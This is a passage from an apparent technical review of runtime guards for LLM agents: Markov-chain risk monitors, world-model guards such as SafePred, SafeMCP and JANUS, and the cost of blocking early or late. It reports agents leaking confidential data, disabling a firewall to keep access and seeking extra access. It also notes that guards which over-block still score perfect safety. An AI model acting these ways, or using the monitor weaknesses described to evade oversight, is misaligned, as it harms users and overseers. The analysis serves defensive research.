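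SafetyDrift tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels, called safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading credentials puts the run at the elevated level. A run in which the agent accesses sensitive data, uses the network and takes an irreversible action reaches the violated level and stays there.

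In the fitted chain, the probability of an eventual violation is 1 from every level. This is because "violated" is the only level at which a run can end; the chain has no state for a run that has finished its task. From the critical level, for instance, the chance of a violation is about 7% per step, so the chance of avoiding one is 48% over ten steps and 3% over fifty, and it approaches zero as the run continues. Dhodapkar and Pishori instead attribute the result to data exposure and tool power never decreasing.

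Real runs end, and 186 of the 357 recorded runs (52%) violated the policy. An enforcer that used the infinite-horizon probability would get the same value for every action, so any threshold below 1 would block everything and a threshold of 1 would block nothing. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents complete their tasks and stop, and their monitor uses the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps.

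A limited horizon can miss violations that come late. In the example with ten opportunities for a release, the violation occurs only when the session closes. An enforcer with a five-step horizon would therefore give the copy a risk of zero. Adding a "finished" state avoids both problems, because the engineer can then compute the risk over the whole run without forcing every run to fail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does this by giving each chain one end state for success and one for failure.

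### Points of no return that an agent can still avoid

Dhodapkar and Pishori define a point of no return as a state from which the probability of a violation within five steps is above 85%. They fitted a separate chain for each of four task categories and found such points only in research and communication tasks, where the risk was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. The risk was between 56% and 67% from every level in data handling, and it stayed below 5% in system administration and code debugging.

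An agent that has passed a point of no return in this sense can still avoid a violation, so it is not in a dead end. After reading a confidential file, for example, it can leave the email unsent or remove the confidential parts. The 96.9% describes what this agent usually did in these tasks when nobody intervened. A different prompt might lower that figure considerably, but it could not get an agent out of a dead end.

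The violation in these tests is also an identifiable step. An enforcer that tracks the same three facts could wait until the agent proposes an action that would move the run to the violated level, and then refuse it. An earlier warning is useful only if it helps the agent finish the task compliantly, for example by using anonymised data from the start. The tests don't measure this, because they score warnings on recorded runs, where a warning can't change what the agent does.

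Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the labels may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks, which was 100%. The classifier detects that the agent sent an email after accessing sensitive data, but it doesn't check the email's contents, so a run can count as a leak even if the agent removed all personal details.

### The same score from the task category alone

For the main test, Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted the chains to 285 traces and tested the monitor on another 72. The monitor detected 94.7% of violating runs, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and gave false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A keyword filter detected 44.7%, with false alarms on 55.9% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

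The monitor knew which category each task belonged to, and the categories had very different violation rates. It is therefore worth working out how well the category would do without the chain. The test set contained 38 violating and 34 safe runs, and the split preserved the proportions of categories and outcomes. If it did so evenly, the test set looked like this:

| Task category | All runs (violating / safe) | Test runs (violating / safe) |
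|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Data handling | 80 / 20 | 16 / 4 |
| System administration and code debugging | 6 / 151 | 2 / 30 |
| Total | 186 / 171 | 38 / 34 |

A monitor that flagged every research, communication and data-handling run, and no others, would catch 36 of the 38 violating runs (94.7%) and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). Both percentages equal the published result.

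The published risks make it plausible that SafetyDrift flagged exactly these runs. The five-step risk is at least 56% at every level in data handling and below 5% at every level in the two technical categories. A monitor with any single threshold between those values would flag all data-handling runs and no technical ones. It would also flag every communication run that reached the mild or elevated level, and a run has to reach one of those levels before it can violate the policy. The match doesn't prove that these were the flagged runs, because the actual test set may have differed slightly from an even split, and another combination of flags could give the same totals.

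The headline figures therefore give no evidence that tracking the agent's steps improves detection beyond knowing the kind of task. They do suggest that task category strongly predicts violations in this data set, which could help an engineer decide where to add closer checks. The comparison with the other monitors is also uneven, because the keyword filter did not use the category and the language-model judge assessed each step without a category-specific violation rate.

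The chain may still help with timing. A monitor based on the category alone would warn before the agent had done anything, and blocking then would cancel all the work in two categories. SafetyDrift typically warned when the run reached the mild level. An engineer would have to let agents continue after each kind of warning and compare the results to find out whether the later warning is a better time to intervene.

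A more informative detection test would use runs from a single category. Data handling has 80 violating runs and 20 safe ones, so it could show whether a monitor that follows the agent's steps can separate the two groups. The test would also keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each task between five and ten times and split the runs by category and outcome, so the chains could be trained on one run of a task and tested on another.

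### When the current state leaves out too much

A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. If the state omits something relevant, the chain averages over different situations and may estimate the risk of each one incorrectly.

Suppose half of all holds are for routine reviews, and the legal department has a 20% chance of lifting these at each opportunity. The other half are for lawsuits and never end during a session. The average chance of a release at the first opportunity is still 10%, but the chance of no release in ten opportunities is 55%, because the lawsuit holds always last. If the engineer adds the type of hold to the state, the risk is 11% for routine reviews and 100% for lawsuits. With a threshold of 30%, the enforcer can then allow copies under routine-review holds and refuse them under lawsuit holds. Without the type of hold, it would estimate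 the risk at 55% in both cases and refuse all the copies.

SafetyDrift's data contain the same problem. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all four categories, the five-step risk was 46.3% from the mild level but only 29.5% from the critical level. The mild level looked riskier because many of the runs that reached it were communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, whereas the critical level occurred in all categories. Within each category, higher levels had higher risks, as expected.

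Earlier steps can matter in the same way. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that a first-order chain, which uses only the current level, predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the level before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test rejected the first-order assumption, but they kept the simpler chain because a monitor that also used the previous level had the same detection and false-alarm rates. If the task category determines which runs the monitor flags, a better model of the steps would not change those rates.

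The engineer can often put the relevant history into the state. Some traffic laws in the ProbGuard tests depend on what the car did over several moments, so Wang and Sun added a fact that records whether the car broke the law in the last 100 frames. For an agent, the state could include how long a duty has been open or whether the agent has ignored a reminder.

Each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, which leaves fewer observations for each. SafetyDrift's three facts have 60 possible combinations, and its training runs contain 2,375 transitions, or about 40 per combination. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate that a chain with five levels needs about 200 traces to predict the next level reliably, and that the 60-state version would need more. ProbGuard makes a similar tradeoff by learning a separate chain for each task or environment. This avoids mixing different situations, but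 the system has no chain for a task the agent has never done.

An engineer can test whether a chain fits before relying on it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses two tests, and a chain must pass both. The first compares how long successful runs take in the logs and in the fitted chain. The second compares the chain with a second-order version using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs goodness of fit against the number of parameters.

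Both tests are needed because the first can miss a dependence on history. In the paper's simulations, the test of run lengths rejected none of the 15 sets of traces generated from a second-order chain, while the comparison of orders rejected all 15. This shows that the tests can detect one known fault in simulated traces, but the paper leaves testing real agent traces to future work. For a safety enforcer, the engineer should also compare the timing of violations, since the first test covers only successful runs.

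Such tests are still needed despite ProbGuard's statistical guarantee. The guarantee limits the error from having a finite number of traces, but it assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. If the two types of hold were combined into one state, the enforcer would assign the same risk to two very different situations, even with a million traces.

### Agents that behave differently after training

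A fitted chain describes one agent with one prompt and one set of tools. If the operator switches to another language model, the true probabilities may change while the stored ones stay the same.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 19 traces with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, and compared them with 182 Sonnet traces on the same tasks. The chance of moving directly from the mild level to a violation was 11.6% for Haiku and 11.9% for Sonnet. They suggest that the structure of the tasks may matter more than the model, but say that 19 traces are too few for a firm conclusion. Both models come from the same developer, so the comparison is even weaker evidence about switching to another developer's model.

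The enforcer also changes what the agent does. An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another tool or asking the user for help, but the engineer usually fits the chain to runs without enforcement, which contain no examples of this. After deploying the enforcer, the engineer should therefore collect new traces and record refusals as part of the state.

These new traces don't show how a halted run would have ended. If the engineer counts every halted run as a violation, the chain will appear to confirm the enforcer's decisions. If the engineer counts them all as compliant, the estimated risk will fall and the enforcer will start to allow dangerous actions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* handles runs that stop early by counting the steps before the interruption and assigning no outcome. This is less misleading, but the engineer still has to try blocked actions in a test environment to learn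 what follows them.

Another option is to update the model while the agent is working. Dantas and colleagues mention AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process during operation. This model represents the agent's choices separately from their uncertain results, so an enforcer can compare the risks of different actions from the same state. Updating helps with gradual change, but after a sudden change the model needs new observations before its estimates are reliable again. Until then, the operator can go back to enforcing the rules alone, or refer irreversible actions to a person.

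## Using a language model to predict consequences

A Markov chain learns from recorded runs, so it helps little with a task the agent has never done. A language model can still predict consequences in that case, because its training data describe many kinds of software and their usual effects. Several guards published in 2026 use a world model, which predicts what a proposed action will change. The guard then gives the prediction to the agent as advice, refuses the action, or does both.

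Suppose the storage system has a "sync folder" tool, and the engineer who wrote the record-copying rules did not know that the tool duplicates every file in the folder. An automaton that reacts only to "copy" would let the agent sync a folder containing a record under a hold. A world model given the tool's description might predict that the call would copy the record.

### How SafePred checks an action

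*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. In the paper's main example, an agent changes the system's Python version to get a project running. The project works, but package managers and services that need the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

Before the run, a language model turns the organisation's safety documents into a list of rules and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. It then handles each proposed action as follows:

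1. It gives the world model a text version of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
2. The world model predicts the immediate change on the screen.
3. It describes the longer-term effect in words, such as whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or changes something irreversibly.
4. It lists the rules that the action would violate and explains why. SafePred converts this list into a risk score.
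5. If the score is within a set threshold, the action runs.
6. Otherwise, SafePred sends the agent an explanation and a suggested alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a preset number of attempts.

In the third step, the world model does not list possible sequences of actions, as a lookahead search would. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating several steps because errors accumulate and the screen can change unexpectedly. The drawback is that an engineer gets a description of the future but no set of continuations to check.

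Because of the general rule about serving the task, an action can also get a high risk score without being dangerous. In one recorded case, SafePred gave a high score to an agent that kept repeating an action without making progress. In another, the agent was about to type "password" at an administrator prompt, and SafePred's guidance led it to wait for the user instead.

### What SafePred's tests show about delayed harm

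Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the share of runs that complied with the policy rose from 87% to 99%, and task completion rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, a set of web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. Both can improve on such tasks because an agent that ignores the planted instructions can continue with the user's request.

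The evidence on delayed harm is much weaker. Chen and colleagues selected 44 of the OS-Harm tasks for long-term risk and report that the agent completed 35% of them, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the tasks completed among the other 56 leaves 11 (25%), compared with 10 without a guard. The number of compliant runs on the long-term tasks rose from 41 to 44. Both gains disappeared when the developers removed the long-term prediction, which suggests that it helped, but the gains were small. A generic safety prompt also produced 44 compliant runs, although the agent then completed only one task.

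SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions in recorded WASP runs. If such errors were independent, a run of 20 safe actions would have a 60% chance of at least one false flag. A false flag does less harm here than under a guard that halts the run, because the agent can propose another action. On OS-Harm, the checks raised average token use from about 133,000 to 248,000 and almost tripled latency.

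The choice of world model also affects compliance and completion. Chen and colleagues found that smaller models without special training often rated reasonable exploration as high risk, and one of them reduced completion to 19%, below the unguarded agent's 22%. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on predictions from larger models. With this model, the agent achieved 94% compliance and 23% completion, but the training examples came from OS-Harm, the same benchmark they used for testing.

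### SafeMCP hides tools as well as blocking calls

Agents often find and call tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts a guard on the server that offers the tools. When the agent proposes a call, a trained language model predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. A critical state is acceptable, but an action available in it could cause a serious failure. SafeMCP blocks calls that lead to unsafe states. After other calls, it removes the tools it classifies as dangerous from the list that the agent sees next. For example, an agent with administrator access might disable a firewall to keep its connection open. If the firewall tool has been removed, the agent may open a single port instead.

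Wang and colleagues formally define an unsafe state much like a dead end. It is either a catastrophic failure or a state from which every available action is certain to lead to another unsafe state. They define the unsafe region as the largest set with this property, but that set contains every state, because every action leads to some state. They presumably meant the smallest such set, which an engineer can build by working backwards from the failures.

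SafeMCP's proof that a safe choice always exists has another gap. According to the proof, every state outside the unsafe region has an action with no chance of entering it, but the definition of the region guarantees only an action that is not certain to enter it. If each available action has a 50% chance of causing a failure, the state is outside the region but has no risk-free action, so the agent could complete the task safely but cannot guarantee it. In practice, SafeMCP uses a language model to estimate which states are unsafe instead of computing the region.

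Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP on two benchmarks. ToolEmu has 144 tasks with risks such as vague instructions, and their own PowerSeeking Bench has 112 prompts that tempt an agent to acquire extra access.

| Test | Agent | Safety score, without → with SafeMCP | Utility score, without → with SafeMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | GPT-4o | 0.42 → 0.99 | 0.25 → 0.22 |
| ToolEmu | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.54 → 0.42 |
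| PowerSeeking Bench | GPT-4o mini | 0.37 → 0.92 | 0.17 → 0.35 |

On AgentHarm, which pairs 176 harmful requests with 176 benign ones, SafeMCP reduced a GPT-4o agent's average score for carrying out harmful requests from 0.51 to 0.17, while the score on benign requests fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. SafeMCP refused 1% of benign requests, compared with 31% for Llama Guard 3, a general content filter. This refusal rate does not count cases where SafeMCP hid a tool that the agent needed, which can appear only in the score on benign requests.

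Wang and colleagues built SafeMCP's training data with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, which gave it an advantage on those two benchmarks, although they kept the test tasks separate. On Agent-SafetyBench, for which it had no specific training, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 31.2% to 77.6%, a large gain but well below the 0.99 on ToolEmu.

### JANUS trains the forecast to help the verdict

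*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model, VANGUARD, to summarise what may happen later in a run and then judge the run using the history and that summary. Training rewards a summary for matching the recorded continuation and for leading to a correct verdict. The training data contain 75,180 partial runs with simulated tool results, each labelled by GPT-5.5 as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe.

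VANGUARD had the lowest rate of successful attacks or unsafe outcomes among the guards tested on four benchmarks. It reduced the rate from 84.2% to 7.5% on LPS-Bench, which covers long computer tasks, and from 16.6% to 5.4% on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The agent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's 97 benign tasks, the same as without a guard. The gain of 5.1 percentage points in benign completion reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the average of other guards.

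Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts affect VANGUARD's performance. When they removed the forecast summary during use, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and benign completion fell from 68.0% to 55.7%. When they instead supplied a summary of the true continuation, the attack success rate fell to 5.2%. VANGUARD was trained to judge with a summary present, so removing it may have caused errors regardless of what the summary contained. The improvement with true summaries is better evidence that accurate content helps.

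When Xiong and colleagues gave more weight to correct verdicts in the reward for summaries, attack success fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but benign completion also fell, from 68.0% to 46.4%. They suggest that this version may over-block. VANGUARD also did much worse when it could use only the first quarter of each run, with an average attack success rate of 28.0%.

### DreamGuard and SeerGuard

A world model doesn't have to produce text. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network that compresses the run so far into a fixed-size list of numbers and updates it at each step. DreamGuard computes two scores from the predicted next state, one for immediate danger and one for risk building up over the run. It blocks an action when the immediate score passes one threshold, and holds it for a cautious intervention when the combined evidence passes another. Lin and colleagues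 set both thresholds using safe runs, to limit false alarms.

DreamGuard averages 25 milliseconds per call because it doesn't use a large language model. In a live test, it reached a safety rate of 72.92% and preserved 90.38% of task utility. On long runs that ended in a hazard, it intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time. The last figure doesn't cover safe runs, so a guard that stopped every run at its first step would usually score even higher.

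*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a phone. It first screens the user's instruction. If the instruction is safe, a world model predicts each action's meaning and the next screen before the action runs, and the guard checks for risks in ten categories, including prompt injection and harmful content. In such a design, the instruction filter alone could account for any fall in unsafe behaviour, so an engineer should measure the two parts separately.

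### Comparing optional advice with a veto

The developers' tests mostly compare complete guards. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead varied how much influence the prediction had, using three settings. In the first, the agent received no prediction. In the second, it could consult a world model but could ignore its prediction. In the third, the guard checked each eligible action and could veto it, and the agent then had to propose a revision. The predictions followed SafePred's approach, and by default the same language model served as both agent and world model.

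HarnessAudit tests agents on digital workflows such as filing reports and handling complaints. Its safety adherence score falls when an agent crosses limits on tools, resources or information flows. The other benchmark, IS-Bench, uses simulated household tasks, and "safe success" means that a run was confirmed to pass both the task and safety checks. Each cell below gives the results for no prediction, optional prediction and a veto, in order.

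| Agent | HarnessAudit: safety adherence | HarnessAudit: completion | IS-Bench: safe success | IS-Bench: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
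| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

On HarnessAudit, the veto raised safety adherence for all four agents. GPT-5.6-Terra's adherence rose by 5.78 points, but its task completion fell by 4.66 points. Gemini-3.7-Flash's adherence rose by 2.69 points, and its task completion barely changed. The household results were less favourable. Safe success rose by 12.6 points for Gemini-3.7-Flash, fell by 7.1 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and changed little for the other two agents.

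Optional prediction had no consistent benefit, partly because the agents seldom asked for it. They consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit runs and in at most 16% of IS-Bench runs. After consulting it on HarnessAudit, they changed their next action about 90% of the time, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was between 0% and 20%. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) also found that agents were reluctant to consult a world model, and that agents with larger or more capable models were more reluctant. Their agents also misused forecasts, for instance by considering only one possible future or trusting their own reasoning over the simulation.

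When consulting the world model was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never did so on IS-Bench, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower than with no prediction. The forecasts can't have caused this drop, so it must come from chance or from some other difference between the settings, such as the extra tool in the agent's instructions. Gaps of a few points on IS-Bench are therefore weak evidence that prediction helps or hurts.

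Zhao and colleagues also paired Qwen3.5-27B with other world models on HarnessAudit. The veto raised the agent's safety adherence by 2.7 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash and by 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made its own predictions. Task completion fell by between 1 and 2.5 points whichever model made the predictions.

The veto also raised mean token use per task on HarnessAudit from about 135,000 to 850,000, a 6.31-fold increase. On IS-Bench, the increase was 3.15-fold. Most of the additional text consists of world-model requests, repeated copies of the history and rules, and the agent's revised proposals.

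### Why forecasts miss more risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately on recorded runs. They gave seven models the history and a proposed action, then asked whether the step at a given horizon would be risky. Horizon 1 was the proposed action, and horizon 2 was the agent's next action. The longest horizon was 6 on HarnessAudit and 3 on IS-Bench.

Several models had much lower risk recall after horizon 1. Recall is the share of risky steps that a model flags. The models also became worse at naming the rule the agent would break. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most steps were safe. For example, if 10 of 100 steps are risky and a model flags three of them with no false alarms, it classifies 93 steps correctly but misses seven risky ones.

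Violations at later steps are harder to predict because the world model must also predict what the agent will do. At horizon 1, the model receives the action it must judge, but at horizon 4 it has to predict the agent's next three actions and the results of its tools. Some models simulated these steps one at a time, so that an early mistake can affect every later prediction, while others judged the later step directly. Neither method was consistently better. With Qwen3.5-27B and the full rules at horizon 6 on HarnessAudit, simulation was more accurate but direct prediction found more of the risks.

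The decline was not universal. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, had fairly stable recall when it predicted directly, and some models recovered at later horizons on IS-Bench. The test is also stricter in one respect than an enforcer needs, because models must predict the exact step at which a violation occurs. A model that correctly predicts a violation but places it one step too early gets both steps wrong. An enforcer deciding whether to allow a copy needs to determine whether the run can still comply, regardless of which step would break the rule.

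### High safety scores from inverted predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback under the veto to test whether the content of a prediction affects the result. Four alterations removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, damaged its key words or filled it with empty phrases. A fifth inverted the prediction, permitting actions forecast to be dangerous and refusing those forecast to be safe. The table gives safety adherence followed by task completion on HarnessAudit. In the last row, the result of a trial run replaces the forecast.

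| Source of feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction with veto | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted prediction with veto | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result with veto | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B scored higher on safety with inverted predictions than with normal ones, but completed hardly any of its work. Suppose a world model rates 90 of 100 proposed actions as safe. After inversion, the guard refuses those 90 and allows the 10 that looked dangerous. The agent then rarely gets far enough into a task to break a rule. Safety adherence starts at a full score and loses points for violations, so an agent that does almost nothing scores well. Gemini-3.7-Flash had a perfect safety score while completing 4.7% of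 its work.

A guard that predicts consequences accurately and one that refuses nearly everything can therefore have the same safety score. Their completion scores would differ here, because accurate refusals would leave most compliant work intact.

The four alterations that changed only the explanation are weaker evidence against prediction than they may appear. They kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so real predictions could still have influenced which actions the guard refused. When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist without meaningful predictions. The result more narrowly suggests that the explanation did not produce the safety gain but did help the agent find a useful alternative. For Gemini-3.7-Flash,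 however, removing, replacing or damaging the explanation reduced both safety and completion.

Two runs show how a forecast can fail to help. In one, an agent prepared a compliance report and received a forecast of zero risk. It filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded an access violation. In the other, an agent had to pour water near a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and passed on the world model's recommendation to switch off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guard allowed it. The strip was still on, and the run failed its safety check.

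### Trying one action in a sandbox

A guard can try an action in a sandbox and observe the result instead of predicting it. Zhao and colleagues copied the current state into a separate environment, ran the proposed action there and checked the result against the rules. The real action went ahead only if the guard accepted the result.

For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the trial was clearly better than a forecast, raising safety adherence by 10.2 points and completion by 1.5. For the other two agents, safety was about the same as with normal predictions. All three agents still committed violations, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to later decisions that do not preserve the safety of the tested step. The trial can also miss a violation that none of the available safety checks covers.

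A sandbox trial does not detect dead ends by itself, because making a copy under a permanent hold succeeds without breaking a rule. An engineer can detect them by passing the state observed in the trial to the rules automaton. This works only for tools that the engineer can duplicate or simulate accurately. For example, sending a trial email to a test server does not show how the real recipient will respond.

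### Why the developers' results look better

Zhao and colleagues' results conflict less with the developers' results than the title of the Zhao paper suggests. Zhao and colleagues' veto raised safety adherence on HarnessAudit with every agent. The developers also reported losses of useful work. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.54 to 0.42 on ToolEmu under SafeMCP. The remaining disagreement has several possible explanations.

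Zhao and colleagues tested different guards. They prompted general-purpose models to make predictions in SafePred's style, and did not test the trained models from SafeMCP, JANUS or DreamGuard. Training may matter a great deal, since removing the forecasting task from VANGUARD's training raised the average attack success rate from 7.2% to 14.9%. SafePred's main tests also paired GPT-4o with a separate world model, whereas Zhao and colleagues used newer agents that usually checked their own proposals.

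The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. Without a guard, GPT-4o complied with the policy in 54.8% of WASP runs, and the unguarded failure rate on LPS-Bench was 84.2%. Many of the developers' tests involve planted instructions or openly harmful requests, which a guard may recognise without predicting far ahead. HarnessAudit includes subtler mistakes, such as using a record that the agent's role doesn't allow it to use. A guard that lacks the relevant access rule, or misreads it, won't predict that violation.

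Finally, the scores measure different things. An attack success rate counts whole runs in which the attack worked or the agent did something unsafe. HarnessAudit deducts points for each kind of boundary violation and gives partial credit for unfinished work. Even on one benchmark, the conclusion can depend on which runs are counted. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success on IS-Bench fell by 1.5 points under the veto when Zhao and colleagues counted all runs, but rose by 2.2 points when they counted only those whose outcome they could fully assess.

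No study has yet tested the trained and prompted guards with the same agents on the same tasks, so an engineer can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the quality of their forecasts.

### What a likely violation leaves unproved

As with Markov chains, a forecast that a violation is likely does not show that it is unavoidable. A world model could produce the same warning about a copy under a legal hold whether or not the legal department can lift the hold.

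The training data also don't distinguish avoidable violations from unavoidable ones. DreamGuard assigns a step a high risk value if a hazard followed soon after in the recorded run, even if the agent could still have avoided it. JANUS also uses one recorded continuation, which shows that a violation happened but not that it was unavoidable. A forecast of no risk is equally inconclusive if the world model predicts only the action's immediate effect.

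A world model can still help show that an action is not a dead end, because one allowed completion is enough to prove it. The enforcer can use the model to generate a sequence of calls that would finish the run within policy, then check that sequence against the rules automaton. If the automaton accepts the sequence, and its calls and events can actually occur, the agent can still comply after taking the action. Failing to find such a sequence doesn't prove that the action is a dead end, because one may still exist.

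The enforcer needs an analysis that covers all completions, such as the backward search, to establish that an action is a dead end. The world model can supply the facts for that analysis. In the "sync folder" example, it predicts that the call will create a copy, and the automaton then shows that a run with a copy under a permanent hold can't end within policy. The refusal is correct if the prediction about the tool is correct, and an engineer can check that prediction by running the tool once on a test folder.

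## Deciding whether to block early or wait, and testing the choice

If an enforcer has established that an action can only lead to a policy violation, it can block the action without stopping any run that would have complied. A probability or a forecast doesn't establish this, so blocking early on that basis may stop a compliant run. The engineer then has to compare the harm of blocking too soon with the harm of blocking too late.

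### What an early stop saves

Suppose an agent is moving ten files between two systems, and the enforcer refuses the seventh move. Six files are now in the new system and four in the old one, and someone has to move the six back. If the enforcer had stopped the agent before the first move, all ten files would still be in the old system.

It would also have saved the work on the first six moves. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that rejecting risky runs early cut token use by 12.05% on average in a comparison with AgentSpec. But a halted run uses fewer tokens whether or not the halt was justified, so part of that saving may come from runs that would have finished safely.

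Other steps can't be repaired. If an agent promises a customer a refund by email and the enforcer then blocks the payment, the customer still has the promise. An early step, such as copying a record under a permanent hold, can also make a duty impossible to meet.

### Violations that a later refusal can prevent

If the violation is a single tool call, such as emailing a confidential file outside the company, a reliable later check can refuse it. Blocking the agent earlier, when it reads the file, then avoids only the wasted work between the read and the email, and any cleanup. There may be no waste or cleanup to avoid if the agent responds to the later refusal by removing the confidential parts and finishing the task.

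Refusing a later action can't fulfill an unmet obligation. The enforcer can refuse to let the record-copying agent end its session, but this doesn't purge the copy. The enforcer also can't refuse an outside event, such as a hold that arrives while the copy is in the folder. The last chance to prevent these violations may come before the agent copies the record. If so, stopping the agent early avoids all the harm from the violation.

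### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the run would violate the policy if nothing stopped it. Let B be the loss from stopping a run that would have complied, and S the loss avoided by stopping a run now, instead of later or not at all, when it would have violated the policy.

Blocking wastes B with probability 1 − p. Letting the run continue forgoes the saving S with probability p. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when pS > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

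p > B/(B + S)

With B = 1 and S = 4, the enforcer should block when the risk is above 0.2. These values might suit an agent that updates customer records, if the user can easily restart the job but a late stop would leave the records inconsistent. With B = 4 and S = 1, the enforcer should block only when the risk is above 0.8. These values might suit an urgent payroll run in which a later check will refuse any forbidden payment. At a risk of 0.5, the enforcer should block the record update and let the payroll run continue.

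The reliability of the later check can change the threshold greatly. Suppose a late stop costs 1, a violation costs 50, and the later check prevents the violation with probability r. Then S = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 50. With B = 4, the thresholds are:

| Chance that a later check prevents the violation | S | Block when risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 80% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 40% |
| 0% | 50 | 7% |

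*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) breaks these costs down further for business processes. Its model includes the cost of intervening, an extra cost if the intervention was unnecessary, the cost of the bad outcome, and effectiveness, which is the share of the bad outcome's cost that intervening prevents. B is the sum of the first two costs. S is the effectiveness multiplied by the cost of the bad outcome, minus the cost of intervening. If S is zero or negative, blocking is never worthwhile.

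In one of their examples, a bank can block a credit card that it suspects a thief is using. Blocking the card costs the bank only a replacement, but a wrongly blocked customer may take their money elsewhere. In another, a Dutch agency pays unemployment benefits to people who may have found work. These people can't switch to a competitor, so a needless check costs nothing beyond the check itself. But the agency often can't recover money it has already paid, so a check becomes less effective with each payment.

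The threshold rises as intervening becomes less effective during a run. Suppose intervening causes a loss of 1, the bad outcome causes a loss of 10, and a needless intervention causes no extra loss. The threshold is 10% if intervening prevents the entire loss from the bad outcome and 20% if it prevents half. If it prevents only a tenth, intervening at best breaks even. Engineers should therefore update their estimate of S as the run proceeds.

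B also depends on how the enforcer intervenes. In ProbGuard's household tests, asking the agent to reconsider reduced task completion far less than halting it did, but left more runs unsafe, so S was smaller too.

The rule assumes that the estimated probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, an engineer can choose the threshold that would have cost least on past runs that were not used to train the risk model. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested this method on four data sets from loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits. The chosen threshold cost less than always intervening, never intervening or using a fixed threshold of 50%, except in one setting where never intervening cost slightly less. The researchers assumed the effect of each intervention rather than measuring it.

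### Waiting for one more step

The break-even rule compares blocking now with letting the run continue. The enforcer can also allow one more step and decide afterwards.

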